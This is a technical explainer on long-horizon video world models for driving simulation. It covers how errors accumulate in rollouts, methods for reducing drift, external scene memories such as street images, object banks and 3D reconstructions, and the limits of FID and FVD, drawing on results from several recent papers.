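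Unlike the matrix LSTM, this update has no forget gate. It multiplies the old state by exactly 1, so nothing fades and the gradient along this path doesn't shrink. But it also can't clear anything out, so every street the car has driven through stays mixed into the same matrix. Gated linear attention did well in the recall test described earlier, but its gate in that test could forget. Xiaomi's gate limits what enters the matrix, which may reduce the crowding without removing it.

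For each head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer), the state S has d × d numbers and a cached token has 2d, so the state takes the space of d/2 tokens, however long the video is. The smallest Wan 2.1 has a head size of d = 128, so its state would take the space of 64 tokens, less than 2% of one 3,520-token latent frame.

Xiaomi reports that this cuts the cache of each linear layer by over 97%. Some layers keep ordinary attention, on a 4:1 schedule. If that means four linear layers for each ordinary one, their combined cache shrinks by roughly 78%. The ordinary layers read only a fixed window, so only the linear layers can carry information from beyond it. The simulator also supplies images rendered from a stored 3D reconstruction, which reduces how much the state has to hold.

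The researchers timed three versions on one GPU while generating 100 latent frames for seven cameras.

| Attention design | One attention layer | One chunk | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cameras and times together | 60.1 ms | 6.48 s | not reported |
| Separate layers for time and for cameras | 23.2 ms | 2.30 s | 37.24 |
| Same, with linear attention over time | 8.4 ms | 1.74 s | 38.08 |

Linear attention made the layer 2.75 times faster but the whole chunk only 1.3 times faster, because attending to past frames is only part of the network's computation. Its compute per step also stays constant as the video gets longer. FID worsened by 2.3%, a small loss in image quality, but the score doesn't show whether the linear layers retain information about a street better or worse than the layers they replaced.

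## Why do rollouts drift even with the recent past in view?

Drift is a rollout's growing departure from a realistic or consistent world, and it can occur even when a video generator has all its recent frames as input. In the OmniDreams tests, FVD nearly tripled between the first and last 5 s of a 20 s rollout, although the context window always held the latest frames. The network had generated those frames itself, and each contained small errors that the next could inherit.

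### Real frames in training, generated frames in a rollout

Engineers commonly train these networks by teacher forcing, in which the network predicts each new frame of a recorded drive from the real frames before it. In a rollout, the network has no real frames after the start, so it predicts from its own output. Suppose it makes the edge of the bus slightly too blurry. In training, the earlier frames were always as sharp as the camera had recorded them, so the network never had to sharpen a blurry bus. It learned to keep the bus looking as it did a moment ago, so it copies the blur and adds a little more.

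*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias. Some papers also use the term for drift, but drift is the visible effect in the rollout of exposure bias, which comes from the training method. *Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained by teacher forcing easily become unstable on video once a rollout runs longer than the training clips.

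### How the errors add up

Suppose that each step adds a new error of size e and multiplies the error already present by r. If E_n is the total after n steps, then

E_n = r E_{n−1} + e

A rollout that starts from real frames has E_0 = 0, so E_1 = e, E_2 = e + re, and

E_n = e (1 + r + r² + ⋯ + r^(n−1)) = e (r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

When r = 1, the sum is ne. The network corrects part of any error in its input when r is below 1, copies the error when r = 1, and amplifies it when r is above 1. r acts on errors going forward much as the Jacobian product acts on gradients going back. The table gives the total error at 10 frames a second.

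| r | 30 steps (3 s) | 100 steps (10 s) | 600 steps (60 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.6e | 10e | 10e |
| 1 | 30e | 100e | 600e |
| 1.01 | 35e | 170e | 39,000e |
| 1.05 | 66e | 2,610e | 10¹⁴e |

At r = 0.9 the total levels off at 10e because the network then corrects a tenth of it, which is e, at every step. The error in an image is bounded, so the largest entries mean only that the scene has collapsed. The formula also assumes that all errors push the same way, as in a slow colour shift. Independent random errors partly cancel, and at r = 1 a hundred of them typically add up to about 10e.

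Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-World*, prove a bound of the same form. They train a second network to recover the previous chunk of video from the current one. If d is the largest gap between the chunk it recovers and the one the generator actually used, and ε is the second network's own error on real video, then

E_n ≤ C^n E_0 + C (d + ε)(C^n − 1)/(C − 1)

Their method trains the generator to make d small, which reduces the error each step adds but doesn't change the growth factor C. The proof assumes that two very different chunks never follow from nearly the same past. Street scenes often break this assumption, since a pedestrian can step left or right from the same spot. Also, once the car has passed a shop front, the second network can't recover it from a chunk that no longer shows it. The bound is therefore more useful as a description of how drift grows than as a guarantee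 for driving video.

### Damping errors also erases memories

A network that multiplies every difference between rollouts by r = 0.9 at each step would limit accumulated error, but it would also forget. Suppose two rollouts are identical except that a pedestrian has walked behind the bus in one of them. The model remembers the pedestrian only as long as what it carries forward differs between the two. At r = 0.9, 4% of that difference remains after 30 steps and 0.003% after 100. At r = 1 the difference survives intact, but the errors reach 100e after 100 steps.

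A network can avoid this trade-off only by treating errors and memories differently, for instance by reducing blur while preserving the pedestrian. That works when the error is recognisable, as blur is in any street. But when a coat shifts slightly from red towards orange, nothing in any single frame shows that the colour is wrong.

Zhang and Agrawala (2025), in *Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation*, describe the same conflict in general video. They call the fading of earlier content forgetting and the build-up of errors drifting. Strengthening memory may spread errors faster, while interrupting the errors, for example by masking past frames or adding noise to them, may worsen forgetting. They also point out that a stronger memory prevents some errors because the network has more evidence for each new frame. In the recursion, stronger memory lowers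 e and raises r, so whether it helps depends on the length of the rollout.

Their network, FramePack, compresses each past frame according to its age. If the latest latent frame takes up L tokens, the one i places before it gets L/λ^i, and the whole past takes up

L (1 + 1/λ + 1/λ² + ⋯) = L λ/(λ − 1)

With λ = 2, the compressed history takes up the space of two full-size latent frames, however long the video. At a typical L of 1,560 tokens per frame, the latent frame eight places back gets about six tokens. If each latent frame covers four camera frames and the video runs at 10 frames a second, that latent frame shows the street about 3 s ago, when the pedestrian stepped behind the bus. Six tokens are unlikely to preserve a distant pedestrian. Zhang and Agrawala also tried schedules that keep the first frame at full size.

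To reduce drift, they changed the order in which the network generates frames. It generates the end of the video first, or works backwards towards a good user-supplied first image, so that it always builds each new section towards a fixed point. They compared this with other designs on 30 s videos. The identity score measures how consistent faces remain, and the last column gives the change in image clarity between the first and last 15% of the frames, in percentage points.

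| Design | Identity kept | Change in clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on past frames | 77.9% | 4.35 |
| Guidance that strengthens the past's influence | 83.4% | 7.35 |
| FramePack, working backwards | 82.1% | 2.25 |

In the first two rows, noise reduced drift but weakened identity, and guidance did the opposite. FramePack did well on both, but it generates video backwards in time. A closed-loop simulator can't do that, because the end of the drive depends on what the policy does along the way. In tests of FramePack variants, a version that worked forwards in time kept only 71.1% of identity, with a clarity change of 3.18, so much of the gain came from the order of generation.

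### Adding noise to past frames

Diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, also prepares a network for imperfect input. Chen and colleagues treat noise as partial masking. A frame with no noise is fully visible, a frame of pure noise is hidden, and the network learns to work with any mixture. During a rollout, they label the frame the network has just generated as slightly noisy, so the network relies less on the frame's exact details.

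A small calculation shows why this damps errors and facts together. Suppose that a detail varies around zero with variance 1, and that the network sees it with noise of variance σ². The best linear estimate of the detail multiplies the observed value by

1/(1 + σ²)

With σ² = 1/9, that factor is 0.9. If the network had only the latest frame, each step would shrink both errors and true details by a tenth. A longer window helps preserve true details. If ten past frames show the same detail with independent noise, the factor rises to 0.989.

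Chen and colleagues trained a recurrent version on Minecraft gameplay and on walks through simulated mazes. It produced stable rollouts of 1,000 frames, much longer than the training sequences, while the same network trained by teacher forcing soon diverged. They judged these videos by eye, and a stable rollout doesn't show that the maze stayed the same.

Their robot experiment tests memory more directly. A robot arm had to swap an apple and an orange using a third slot, so it had to remember where each fruit had started. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. When the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera, and labelled those images as noisy, it still succeeded in 76%. A model that had to treat the disturbed images as accurate succeeded in 48%. The label let the network rely on its hidden state when the camera was unreliable. In a driving rollout, nobody knows which details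 of a generated frame are wrong, and a label that covers the whole frame makes the network give less weight to the pedestrian's coat as well as to a blurred kerb.

### Training on the model's own rollouts

Self Forcing, by Huang and colleagues, addresses the cause of exposure bias by training the network on context that contains its own errors. The network generates each training video chunk by chunk from its own earlier chunks, using the same key-value cache as in a real rollout.

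This requires a different loss. By the fifth chunk, the generated car may have taken a turning that the recorded car did not, and comparing the two frame by frame would punish a reasonable future. Self Forcing instead judges the whole video by distribution matching distillation (DMD). The method adds noise to the generated video, and two other networks each estimate how to change it to make it more probable. One learned from real video and the other from the generator's own output. The generator's weights θ then receive the gradient

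∇L = −E[(s_real − s_fake) ∂G/∂θ]

where G is the generated video, E is an average over noise levels, and s_real and s_fake are the two estimates. The difference pushes the generator towards real video and away from its own habits.

A model can train on its own rollouts without passing the gradient back through them. Self Forcing blocks the gradient at the cache of earlier chunks, as *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) points out, and the last training stage of OmniDreams does the same. If a fault in chunk 2 spoils chunk 5, the network learns to cope with that fault when generating chunk 5, but gets no gradient for writing a better cache in chunk 2.

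Removing exposure bias doesn't remove all drift. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that models trained on their own rollouts still show colour shifts and blurring. The recursion suggests one reason. Such training can lower r and e, but the network still makes some new error at every step, and these errors add up as long as it copies old ones faithfully.

*Epona* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related method, called chain-of-forward training, to a driving model. During training, the model predicts from its own earlier predictions, so it learns from the kind of errors it will make when generating video. It generates one frame at a time from a compact summary of the recent frames. Its FVD on nuScenes was 7.4% lower (better) than Vista's, and its longest plausible videos lasted over two minutes (600 frames), compared with Vista's 15 s. Two minutes would cover two cycles of the traffic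 light, but a video can look plausible for that long without the lights changing at the right times.

### Taking fewer steps

Reducing n also limits the total. *LongDWM* (Wang, Wu and Peng, 2025) splits the work between two networks. A coarse network learns from frames a second or so apart and predicts the large changes in the scene. A fine network learns from consecutive frames and fills in the motion between the coarse frames. At one coarse frame a second, a traffic light's cycle takes 60 coarse steps instead of 600. With r = 1.05, ten steps give an error of 12.6e, compared with 2,610e for a hundred. The real reduction is smaller because a street changes more in a second than in a tenth of a second, which makes each coarse step harder to predict.

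The coarse network tends to capture these large changes but lose consistency, so Wang and colleagues use the fine network to correct it. They give both networks the same noisy clip and train the coarse network to match the fine network's estimate at the positions of the coarse frames. A few hundred training steps are enough. The table compares the FVD of the complete system with Vista's on nuScenes.

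| Length | Vista | LongDWM |
|---|---|---|
| 25 frames (2.5 s) | 174.1 | 188.5 |
| 69 frames (6.9 s) | 277.5 | 242.2 |
| 113 frames (11.3 s) | 398.5 | 289.5 |

Vista was better on the shortest clips, and LongDWM pulled ahead only on longer rollouts, as expected if its gain came from errors accumulating more slowly. In an ablation test, most of the gain came from splitting the work, which lowered the FVD of the same base model from 347.7 to 300.3. Distillation lowered it further to 290.6.

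LongDWM also generated the 113 frames in 70 s, against 475 s for Vista, because the fine network can fill several gaps in parallel. But the fine network needs the next coarse frame before it can fill a one-second gap, so in closed-loop simulation a policy that brakes halfway through the gap would not see the effect until the next one.

### Continuous or discrete frames

GAIA-1 and several later driving models turn images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. This should reduce drift, because rounding each value to the nearest token removes any error smaller than half the gap between tokens. The one-neuron memory similarly returns to a resting value after a small disturbance. A larger error, however, produces a different token, and the rounding also discards fine detail. Chen and colleagues mention discrete video tokens as an exception to the instability of teacher forcing, and *Orbis* (2025)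 starts from the observation that discrete models seemed to sustain longer rollouts.

To test this, *Orbis* (2025) trained a continuous and a discrete model on the same encoder. Both could handle long rollouts, but the continuous model was clearly better. It had 469 million parameters and learned from only 280 hours of front-camera video. A successor, *Orbis 2* (2026), summarises the finding by describing continuous representations as less brittle over long horizons. The result weakens the case for rounding as a cure for drift, although one comparison can't rule out that a better vocabulary would help.

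### HorizonDrive: learning to recover

Self Forcing uses a teacher network to evaluate the generated video, but the teacher can evaluate only as much video as it can process in one pass. *HorizonDrive* extends this limit by having the teacher generate a rollout too. An ordinary teacher drifts during its rollout, and the student then learns from damaged video, so the method trains the teacher to recover from drift before distillation begins.

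The starting point is a driving model trained on real history. It reads 11 frames and generates the next 10 or 40, guided by text, a road map, boxes around the road users and the car's own motion. The researchers let this model roll out along recorded drives, so that its frames accumulate errors. They then build training examples that pair a damaged history with the real future:

history ẑ_{s−10}, ..., ẑ_s → target z_{s+1}, ..., z_{s+K}

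Here ẑ is a generated frame, z is a recorded one, s is the point where the history ends, and K is the number of frames to generate. The recorded frames can serve as targets because the rollout follows the recorded map, boxes and motion, so the generated car should be in the same place as the real one. The network learns to follow a smeared street with a sharp one, which pushes r below 1 for the kinds of damage that appeared in training.

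Two schedules control the difficulty. The first begins with examples that jump straight from damaged to real frames, then blends the two over a gradually wider stretch, up to eight frames on each side of the boundary, so the network learns finer corrections. The second starts with histories from late in the rollout, where damage is severe, and moves towards earlier ones. The researchers had found that early errors look alike across scenes, while late ones differ. They regenerate the damaged histories every 2,000 updates because the model's mistakes change as it learns.

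The recovered model then becomes both teacher and student. The teacher stays frozen and generates 40 frames at a time in many denoising steps. The student generates 10 frames at a time in four steps and rolls out for 20 chunks, or 200 frames. After every 40 frames of the rollout, training applies a DMD update to those frames alone, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the rollout.

For the main comparison, the researchers retrained three general methods on the same base model, data and driving inputs. They tested all four on 150 nuScenes drives of about 20 s. The rotation error measures how far the camera's heading in the generated video is from the real one.

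| Method | FID | FVD | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 41.53 | 161.00 | 3.47° |
| Self-Forcing++ (an extension for longer videos) | 28.84 | 147.57 | 3.78° |
| LongLive | 29.05 | 161.41 | 3.28° |
| HorizonDrive | 13.82 | 92.99 | 2.60° |

HorizonDrive's FID was 52% lower and its FVD 37% lower than those of the strongest of the three. On the company's own footage, which has faster driving and more varied scenes, its FVD was 117.3, compared with 374.9 for LongLive. Its FID also stayed level over 19 chunks, while that of Self-Forcing++ rose steadily. This fits the recursion, which predicts level error when r is below 1 and rising error when r is at or above 1, though FID measures that error only indirectly.

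An ablation test separated the effect of a recovered teacher from that of a recovered student.

| Student starts as | Teacher | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Ordinary model | 19.24 | 141.88 |
| Recovered model | Ordinary model | 20.34 | 128.77 |
| Ordinary model | Recovered model | 14.44 | 107.54 |
| Recovered model | Recovered model | 13.82 | 92.99 |

Recovery training helped most in the teacher. A longer training rollout for the student also helped, but only at 20 chunks. The FVD was 135.35 with one chunk and 139.28 with four. Guidance, which strengthens the effect of the driving inputs, caused a separate drift. When applied at all noise levels throughout training, it oversaturated the colours and raised the FVD to 184.06.

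The paper's measurements stop at those 20 s drives. It also shows a rollout of about a minute and a closed-loop run with a planner, but only as examples to judge by eye. The student took 1.8 s to generate 10 frames at 256 × 512 pixels on one NVIDIA 5090 GPU. That is 5.6 frames a second, a little over half the speed of the footage, although the paper describes the student as real-time.

### Facts that have already left the window

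None of these training methods recovers information that the network can no longer access. HorizonDrive's encoder produces one latent frame for each camera frame, so its 11-frame history covers 1.1 s at 10 frames a second. As in OmniDreams, the simulator still stores the hidden pedestrian's position, but the frames that showed their coat have left the history by the time the pedestrian reappears.

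Recovery training can't restore the coat either. If the damaged history contains only the bus and the recorded future contains a red coat, the network can learn at best which coats are common. It learns to repair what would look wrong in any street, which may even erase true details that are unusual. For example, a bus's patchy, faded paint could look like accumulated damage, and the network might replace it with clean paint.

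*AlayaWorld* (2026), a system for generating playable game worlds, treats stability and persistence as separate problems. A stable video keeps its quality as the rollout continues, but it can still lack persistence, which means that a place looks the same when the player returns. To reduce drift, AlayaWorld keeps a bank of errors from earlier rollouts and adds them during training to both the remembered frames and the target, so the network learns to continue from frames that contain errors. To keep places consistent, it relies on a separate 3D record of the scene.

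Keeping more of the recent frames doesn't guarantee that a place will look the same when the camera returns to it. *WorldPack* (2025) tested such returns in 301-frame rollouts, comparing two ways of compressing 22 past frames into the space of four. Giving more space to newer frames, as FramePack does, sometimes helped early in the rollout, when the useful frames were still recent. Giving more space to the frames whose viewpoint best matched the current one preserved the layout of the place more faithfully.

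## What is gained by storing the scene outside the network?

AlayaWorld uses a 3D record outside the video network to keep places consistent. During a rollout, a simulator with this kind of external memory looks up facts about the scene by place or identity. It might file photographs of a street under the street's coordinates and pictures of a pedestrian under a tracking number. Because the network gets the record in one lookup, the training gradient doesn't have to travel back through every step since the car last saw the street. Engineers can also retrain the network on another city without changing the record. If the simulator never writes generated frames into the record, errors in those frames can't damage it.

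A lookup also changes how errors add up. In the previous section, a network that shrank every difference by a tenth at each step limited its errors but also forgot. Suppose instead that at each step the network moves a detail x, such as the colour of a shop front, a fraction p of the way towards a stored value m, and adds a new error e:

x_n = (1 − p) x_{n−1} + p m + e

If the record m is correct, the total error levels off at e/p, or 10e for p = 0.1. The detail doesn't fade, because the pull is towards this particular shop front rather than a typical one. If the record is wrong by b, the error settles at b + e/p, and the network reproduces the mistake for as long as it uses the record.

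### Maps, photographs, 3D models and object records

| Record | Looked up by | What it preserves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map | Position | Lanes, kerbs and crossings | The look of buildings and surfaces |
| Street photographs | Position and direction | Appearance from near where the camera stood | Views from elsewhere |
| 3D reconstruction | Position, from any viewpoint | Shape and appearance of what the cameras saw | Surfaces no camera saw |
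| Object record | Tracking number | The look of one car or person | Where it goes and how it moves |

*X-World 1.6* describes separately trained versions of one model for point clouds (sets of measured 3D points), 3D reconstructions and photographs. In the point-cloud version, software draws the points from the viewpoint of each of the car's seven cameras, as a colour image and a map of distances. A distance of zero marks a spot without points, which the network can fill in. The photograph version avoids building a 3D model by giving the network the images and the camera's line of sight through each image patch.

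X-World takes the paths of road users and the timing of traffic lights from the scenario the engineer sets up. The network then only has to draw the scheduled colour in each frame, without tracking how long a light has been red. This still needs a dedicated part of the network, because the light may change between the four camera frames that share one latent frame. X-World supplies the light's state for each of the four frames and applies it only to the part of the image that shows the signal.

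Engineers can also inspect and edit an external store more easily than a hidden state. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 163 papers that built world models and found only six whose systems let a user query an object's state or a physical parameter during a run.

### How WAM-Sim stores a street and a coat

The simulator in *WAM-Sim0.1* starts from the weights of OmniDreams and reads three records as it generates each chunk.

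The map supplies the road layout. Software draws the lanes as they appear from the car's position in each frame, and an encoder turns the drawings into a grid that matches the video latent. The network adds this grid to the latent before its first layer.

For the background, the simulator searches a database of street images indexed by GPS position. It divides the rollout into segments, by default one for each chunk, and retrieves the nearest image within a set radius that faces a similar direction. If none qualifies, it reuses the image from the previous segment. Each part of the video attends only to the image for its own segment. A search takes less than 5 ms, and the simulator never writes to the database. A 93-frame chunk lasts 9.3 s, so by default a car moving at 30 km/h travels nearly 80 m per image.

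The third record is a bank of road users' appearances. For each one, the system takes the largest view from each of up to four periods and shrinks it to 128 × 128 pixels. It stores the set as 256 tokens under the road user's tracking number and never changes the entry. Only the image region inside that road user's box reads the entry, so one pedestrian's red coat can't affect the person beside them. A full bank of 32 road users takes 8,192 tokens, compared with 84,480 for 93 frames of video.

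When our pedestrian comes out from behind the bus, the traffic simulation supplies the box and the tracking number, and the network uses the bank to render the coat. But the rule that updates the bank takes the latest generated chunk as input, so a pedestrian who first appears during the rollout may be stored as the network rendered them. Locking the entry then preserves any errors in those first views.

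The researchers trained the parts in turn, with 130,000 steps for the map, 15,000 for the street images and 5,000 for the bank. The image stage changed only the new layers that read the images, and the bank stage changed only the new layers that read the bank, so neither could overwrite what the network had already learned.

### What each record contributed

The ablation test used two measures based on features from an image-recognition network. Scene similarity compares the background in generated and recorded frames, and equals 1 when they match. Subject coherence measures how consistent each road user's appearance stays. All four versions received the map.

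| Version | Scene similarity | Subject coherence | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No street images or bank | 0.863 | 0.646 | 81.64 |
| Street images only | 0.911 | 0.659 | 76.68 |
| Bank only | 0.874 | 0.680 | 85.55 |
| Both | 0.910 | 0.681 | 74.20 |

The street images account for nearly all the gain in the background, and the bank for nearly all the gain in road users. With the bank alone, the video as a whole became less realistic (higher FVD). The last row describes the finished model, which was also trained with reinforcement learning. Before that training, the version with both records scored 0.905 and 0.678, so the records produced most of the improvement in these two measures.

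A separate test covered road users who disappear and return. It compared each one's average appearance in up to 92 frames before the gap with its average in up to 92 frames after. A return passed if the similarity reached 0.803, the median for real video of the same events, so real footage passes only about half the time. Light and viewing angle change in real video too, which lowers the similarity. The test included ConsisDrive, which also confines attention to each road user's own region but keeps no stored record.

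| Measure | No memory | ConsisDrive | WAM-Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity after return | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.810 |
| Returns that passed | 46.1% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Similarity, hidden for up to 9.2 s | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.804 |
| Similarity, hidden for 9.2 to 18.4 s | 0.743 | 0.812 | 0.833 |
| Similarity over 27.6 s in continuous view | 0.546 | 0.597 | 0.613 |

Most of the improvement over the version without memory came from confining attention, which ConsisDrive does too. The bank itself added only 0.005 to the average similarity after a return. The model without memory also had a pass rate within four percentage points of real footage, so the test left little room for improvement. The largest gain, for gaps of more than 9.2 s, was measured on only three events, and no gap exceeded 18.4 s.

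### A minute of driving

Differences grew when the researchers extended the rollout to 60 s.

| Measure at 60 s | Without street images or bank | WAM-Sim |
|---|---|---|
| FVD | 286.5 | 137.9 |
| Scene similarity | 0.697 | 0.828 |
| Subject coherence | 0.322 | 0.547 |
| Frames generated per second | 8.00 | 6.94 |
| GPU memory | 45.7 GB | 47.5 GB |

WAM-Sim halved the FVD, but its throughput was 13.3% lower and it used 3.8% more memory. Neither version reached the footage's 10 frames a second. WAM-Sim's overhead depends on the number of road users it tracks, whereas the cache of a context window that holds the whole drive grows with the length of the drive.

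Fifteen assessors also compared videos of 60 scenes. They preferred WAM-Sim to OmniDreams in 52 scenes and to HorizonDrive in 43, although HorizonDrive was not trained on the same footage.

### Reinforcement learning with a fixed store

Adding the records slightly lowered two measures of realism. Subject fidelity, which checks whether a detector can find the road users that should be in the video, fell from 42.16 to 41.74. Physical plausibility, which an AI judge scores from how pedestrians move, fell from 51.45 to 50.91. Reinforcement learning was used to repair this. The model generates 16 videos for each set of inputs, and automatic judges score their image quality, how recognisable the road users are, and physical plausibility. Training moves the network towards the better videos and away from the worse ones.

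With the records, the model's videos moved a distance of 0.087 from those it made before this stage, compared with 0.134 without them. Subject fidelity also rose by 2.26 points with the records and 1.33 without, and physical plausibility by 5.05 points with them and 3.21 without. *WAM-Sim0.1* concludes that the fixed memory limits how far training can pull the model, which makes it harder to raise the scores without improving the video.

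A simpler explanation for the shorter distance is that, with the records, the videos from before and after training share the same street images and object views, so they look more alike even if the weights have moved just as far. The layers that read the records were also kept frozen during this stage. The result is encouraging about catastrophic forgetting, but the distance compares the videos' appearance and doesn't test whether the model lost a skill.

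### Reconstructing the scene in 3D

A photograph shows a street from one point, while a simulated car may pass in a different lane. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* therefore stores the scene as 3D Gaussians, small coloured blobs with a position, size, orientation and opacity, which software can draw from any viewpoint. Its reconstruction network, WorldRec 2.0, produces them in a single pass from images taken by several cameras at several moments. It keeps the static background, G_s, separate from each moving object, G_k. The picture for frame i is

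r_i = render(G_s ∪ T_1(i) G_1 ∪ ⋯ ∪ T_K(i) G_K, camera_i)

where T_k(i) puts object k in its position at that moment. The video network receives this picture with its other inputs and adds detail and whatever the cameras missed.

On the Waymo Open Dataset, views rendered from the reconstruction had a PSNR of 29.88 dB against real images, up from 28.48 dB for the previous version. In regions with moving objects, the PSNR was 25.81 dB and the depth error fell by 34%. On nuScenes, without retraining, the PSNR was 28.37 dB. These scores measure how faithful the reconstruction is. The evidence that it keeps a long rollout consistent is the 45 s example video, as Xiaomi does not compare rollout scores with and without the reconstruction.

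Drawings from a new viewpoint have faults, such as a hole in a wall where a parked van blocked the original camera. A network trained only on perfect drawings would copy the hole. Xiaomi therefore damages some of its training drawings by thinning out objects, cutting holes behind them and distorting depths. X-World instead uses about a million training pairs in which the drawing follows a different path through the street from the real video that the network has to reproduce.

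### Records that are out of date

Stored photographs go out of date as streets change. *Grounding World Simulation Models in a Real-World Metropolis* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in the Seoul World Model, which generates drives through the actual city from a store of 1.2 million street panoramas. If a photograph and a training video come from the same moment, the network can lower its loss by copying everything in the photograph, including a passing van. Seo and colleagues therefore pair each training sequence with photographs from a different time. The buildings appear in both but the van doesn't, so the network learns to copy only what lasts. After this training, its attention maps showed less weight on cars in the photographs.

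The model also uses the photographs to limit drift. It takes the photograph nearest to where the current chunk will end and gives it a position in time beyond that chunk, rather than keeping the first frame as an attention sink. The network then always generates towards a clean image of the street ahead. Unlike FramePack's fixed end point, this target suits a closed-loop simulator, because it lies just beyond the current chunk and the simulator already has the car's path to that point.

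The Decoder's *Naver's Seoul World Model uses actual Street View data to stop AI* reports that the model beat six other video world models on visual quality and consistency over time.

Some changes are permanent, such as a shop's new front. This does no harm in most tests of a driving policy, because the simulator needs to show the same shop front on every visit, even if it is out of date. Problems arise when two records conflict, for instance when a new map shows a lane that is missing from an old photograph. *X-World 1.6* warns that editing the lanes may require matching changes to the stored scene. *WAM-Sim0.1* lists construction zones among the places where its street images may fail.

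### Streets that nobody has recorded

Outside the area that its records cover, X-World generates the scene from what it learned in training. WAM-Sim tested small gaps by deleting street images at random. With 30% missing, scene similarity fell only from 0.910 to 0.904 and FVD rose from 74.2 to 78.6. Neighbouring segments still had their images, so the test gives little evidence about a whole district without any. The Seoul model worked in Busan and Ann Arbor, two cities absent from its training, but it still relies on retrieved photographs.

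If the car returns to a street that the network invented, a read-only database has nothing to retrieve. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory*, address this in general video by writing generated scenes into the store. After each new stretch of video, their system estimates the distance to every visible surface and updates a 3D grid. Each cell holds an estimate D of its distance from the nearest surface and a weight W. A new measurement d with weight w changes them to

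D′ = (W D + w d) / (W + w)

W′ = W + w

The estimate for a wall settles because its measurements are consistent. The system filters out cells with inconsistent measurements, such as those from a walking person. The resulting point map is the spatial memory. The last five frames serve as working memory. The points are too sparse to preserve fine detail, so an episodic memory saves a full frame whenever the camera reveals a large enough new area.

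On 500 unseen clips, views of places the camera had already visited reached a PSNR of 19.10, compared with 12.16 for the best of three other methods, which means about a fifth of the squared error. The drawback is that the store can also record the generator's mistakes. If a building's edge has drifted by the time the system stores it, later frames will repeat the error.

### Appearance without behaviour

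A stored image of a pedestrian doesn't show where they will walk. In Xiaomi's formula, G_k holds an object's appearance and T_k(i) its movement, which has to come from elsewhere. Driving simulators can get it from the separate software that already plans the traffic. The general video model of Wu and colleagues has no such source. It leaves moving objects out of its point map, so once a car has been out of view for more than five frames, the only record of it is a saved frame showing where it used to be.

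Even with the correct path, the network has to invent how the person's arms and legs move along it. WAM-Sim's plausibility scores reflect this, since reinforcement learning improved them and the stored appearances didn't.

A fixed picture also can't reflect changes to the object itself. *WAM-Sim0.1* gives the examples of a car damaged in a collision and a lorry whose load bed opens. In both cases, the bank pulls the image back towards the original appearance. The collision matters most because crashes are among the events that engineers most want to simulate. The researchers propose a store that accepts such changes while preserving the object's identity, but they haven't built it.

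### Do maps and boxes already do enough?

A simulator that receives the lanes, the light's schedule and every road user's position may need little else. OmniDreams could rank driving policies with a memory window of about a second. Xiaomi tested six versions of a policy in its simulator and found that their ranking for dangerous lane changes and late braking matched their ranking in real vehicles. Neither test measured the effect of a longer memory.

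WAM-Sim's minute-long test partly answers this objection, because the version without street images or the bank still received the map and boxes. Between 10 s and 60 s, that version's scene similarity fell from 0.791 to 0.697 and its subject coherence from 0.535 to 0.322. Maps and boxes therefore keep things in the right place but don't preserve their appearance.

Appearance also affects what a driving system can recognise. On nuScenes, the researchers ran an object detector on the generated video. Its score rose from 19.67 to 22.30 when the video model had street images from an open database, compared with 35.54 on the real footage. The road recognition score rose from 68.08 to 70.32, compared with 73.66 on the real footage. The researchers didn't test whether a policy would drive differently as a result.

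The five-minute drive round the block is also untested. A position lookup should return the same photograph on each visit, which would keep the buildings consistent. The skip by the kerb is harder to preserve because it isn't on the map and, if the network invented it, no photograph shows it. The Seoul model is also trained to ignore such temporary objects. The skip will still be there after five minutes only if the simulator has recorded it as an object.

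## How can one tell which failure has ended a rollout?

If the skip by the kerb is missing when the car comes back round the block, drift may have erased it, or the last frame that showed it may have left the context window. The network may never have learned to remember such objects, or it may have learned to and then lost the ability in later training. Each cause needs a different remedy, but FID and FVD, the scores that most papers report, can't distinguish these causes and sometimes miss the failure.

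### A changed street with a perfect score

Suppose a simulated car is waiting opposite a parked blue van. A lorry stops between them and fills the view for 4 s, or 40 frames at 10 frames a second. When it pulls away, the van is white. FID can't detect this change, just as it couldn't detect the bus turning from red to blue.

FVD can also miss a street that changes while hidden from view. *STAGE* (2025), a generator of long driving videos, computes the score on 16-frame segments of each video. Two recorded drives might each have a lorry blocking the view during the same 40 frames. If we cut both at a segment boundary within those frames and swap their endings, the street behind the lorry changes completely in both videos, but every segment is still unaltered real footage. The set of segments is the same as in the original drives, so FID and FVD are both exactly zero.

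Longer segments would include the change, but FVD may not give it much weight. The network that usually supplies its features was trained on 64-frame clips. *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024) describes a model that generated time-lapse videos of skies with collapsed motion, which still had better FVD scores over 128 frames.

### How the scores change with length

*LMGenDrive* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both scores on rollouts of 8 to 128 frames. Its system joins a language model, which reads camera images and driving instructions, to a diffusion model that generates the views from three cameras in CARLA. The system produces eight frames per pass, at 10 frames a second, so the longest rollout takes 16 passes.

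| Frames | Seconds | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 286 |
| 32 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 435 |
| 128 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 981 |

FID worsened with every increase in length, from 7.4 at 16 frames to 7.8 at 24 and 12.8 at 64. FID and FVD both rose by about half up to 32 frames, but FVD rose faster after that. Over the whole range, FVD rose 3.4-fold and FID 2.4-fold. Shao and colleagues conclude that coherence over time is more sensitive to length than the quality of single frames. In the long videos they saw distant objects drift, road users move inconsistently and the scene gradually depart from the driving instruction.

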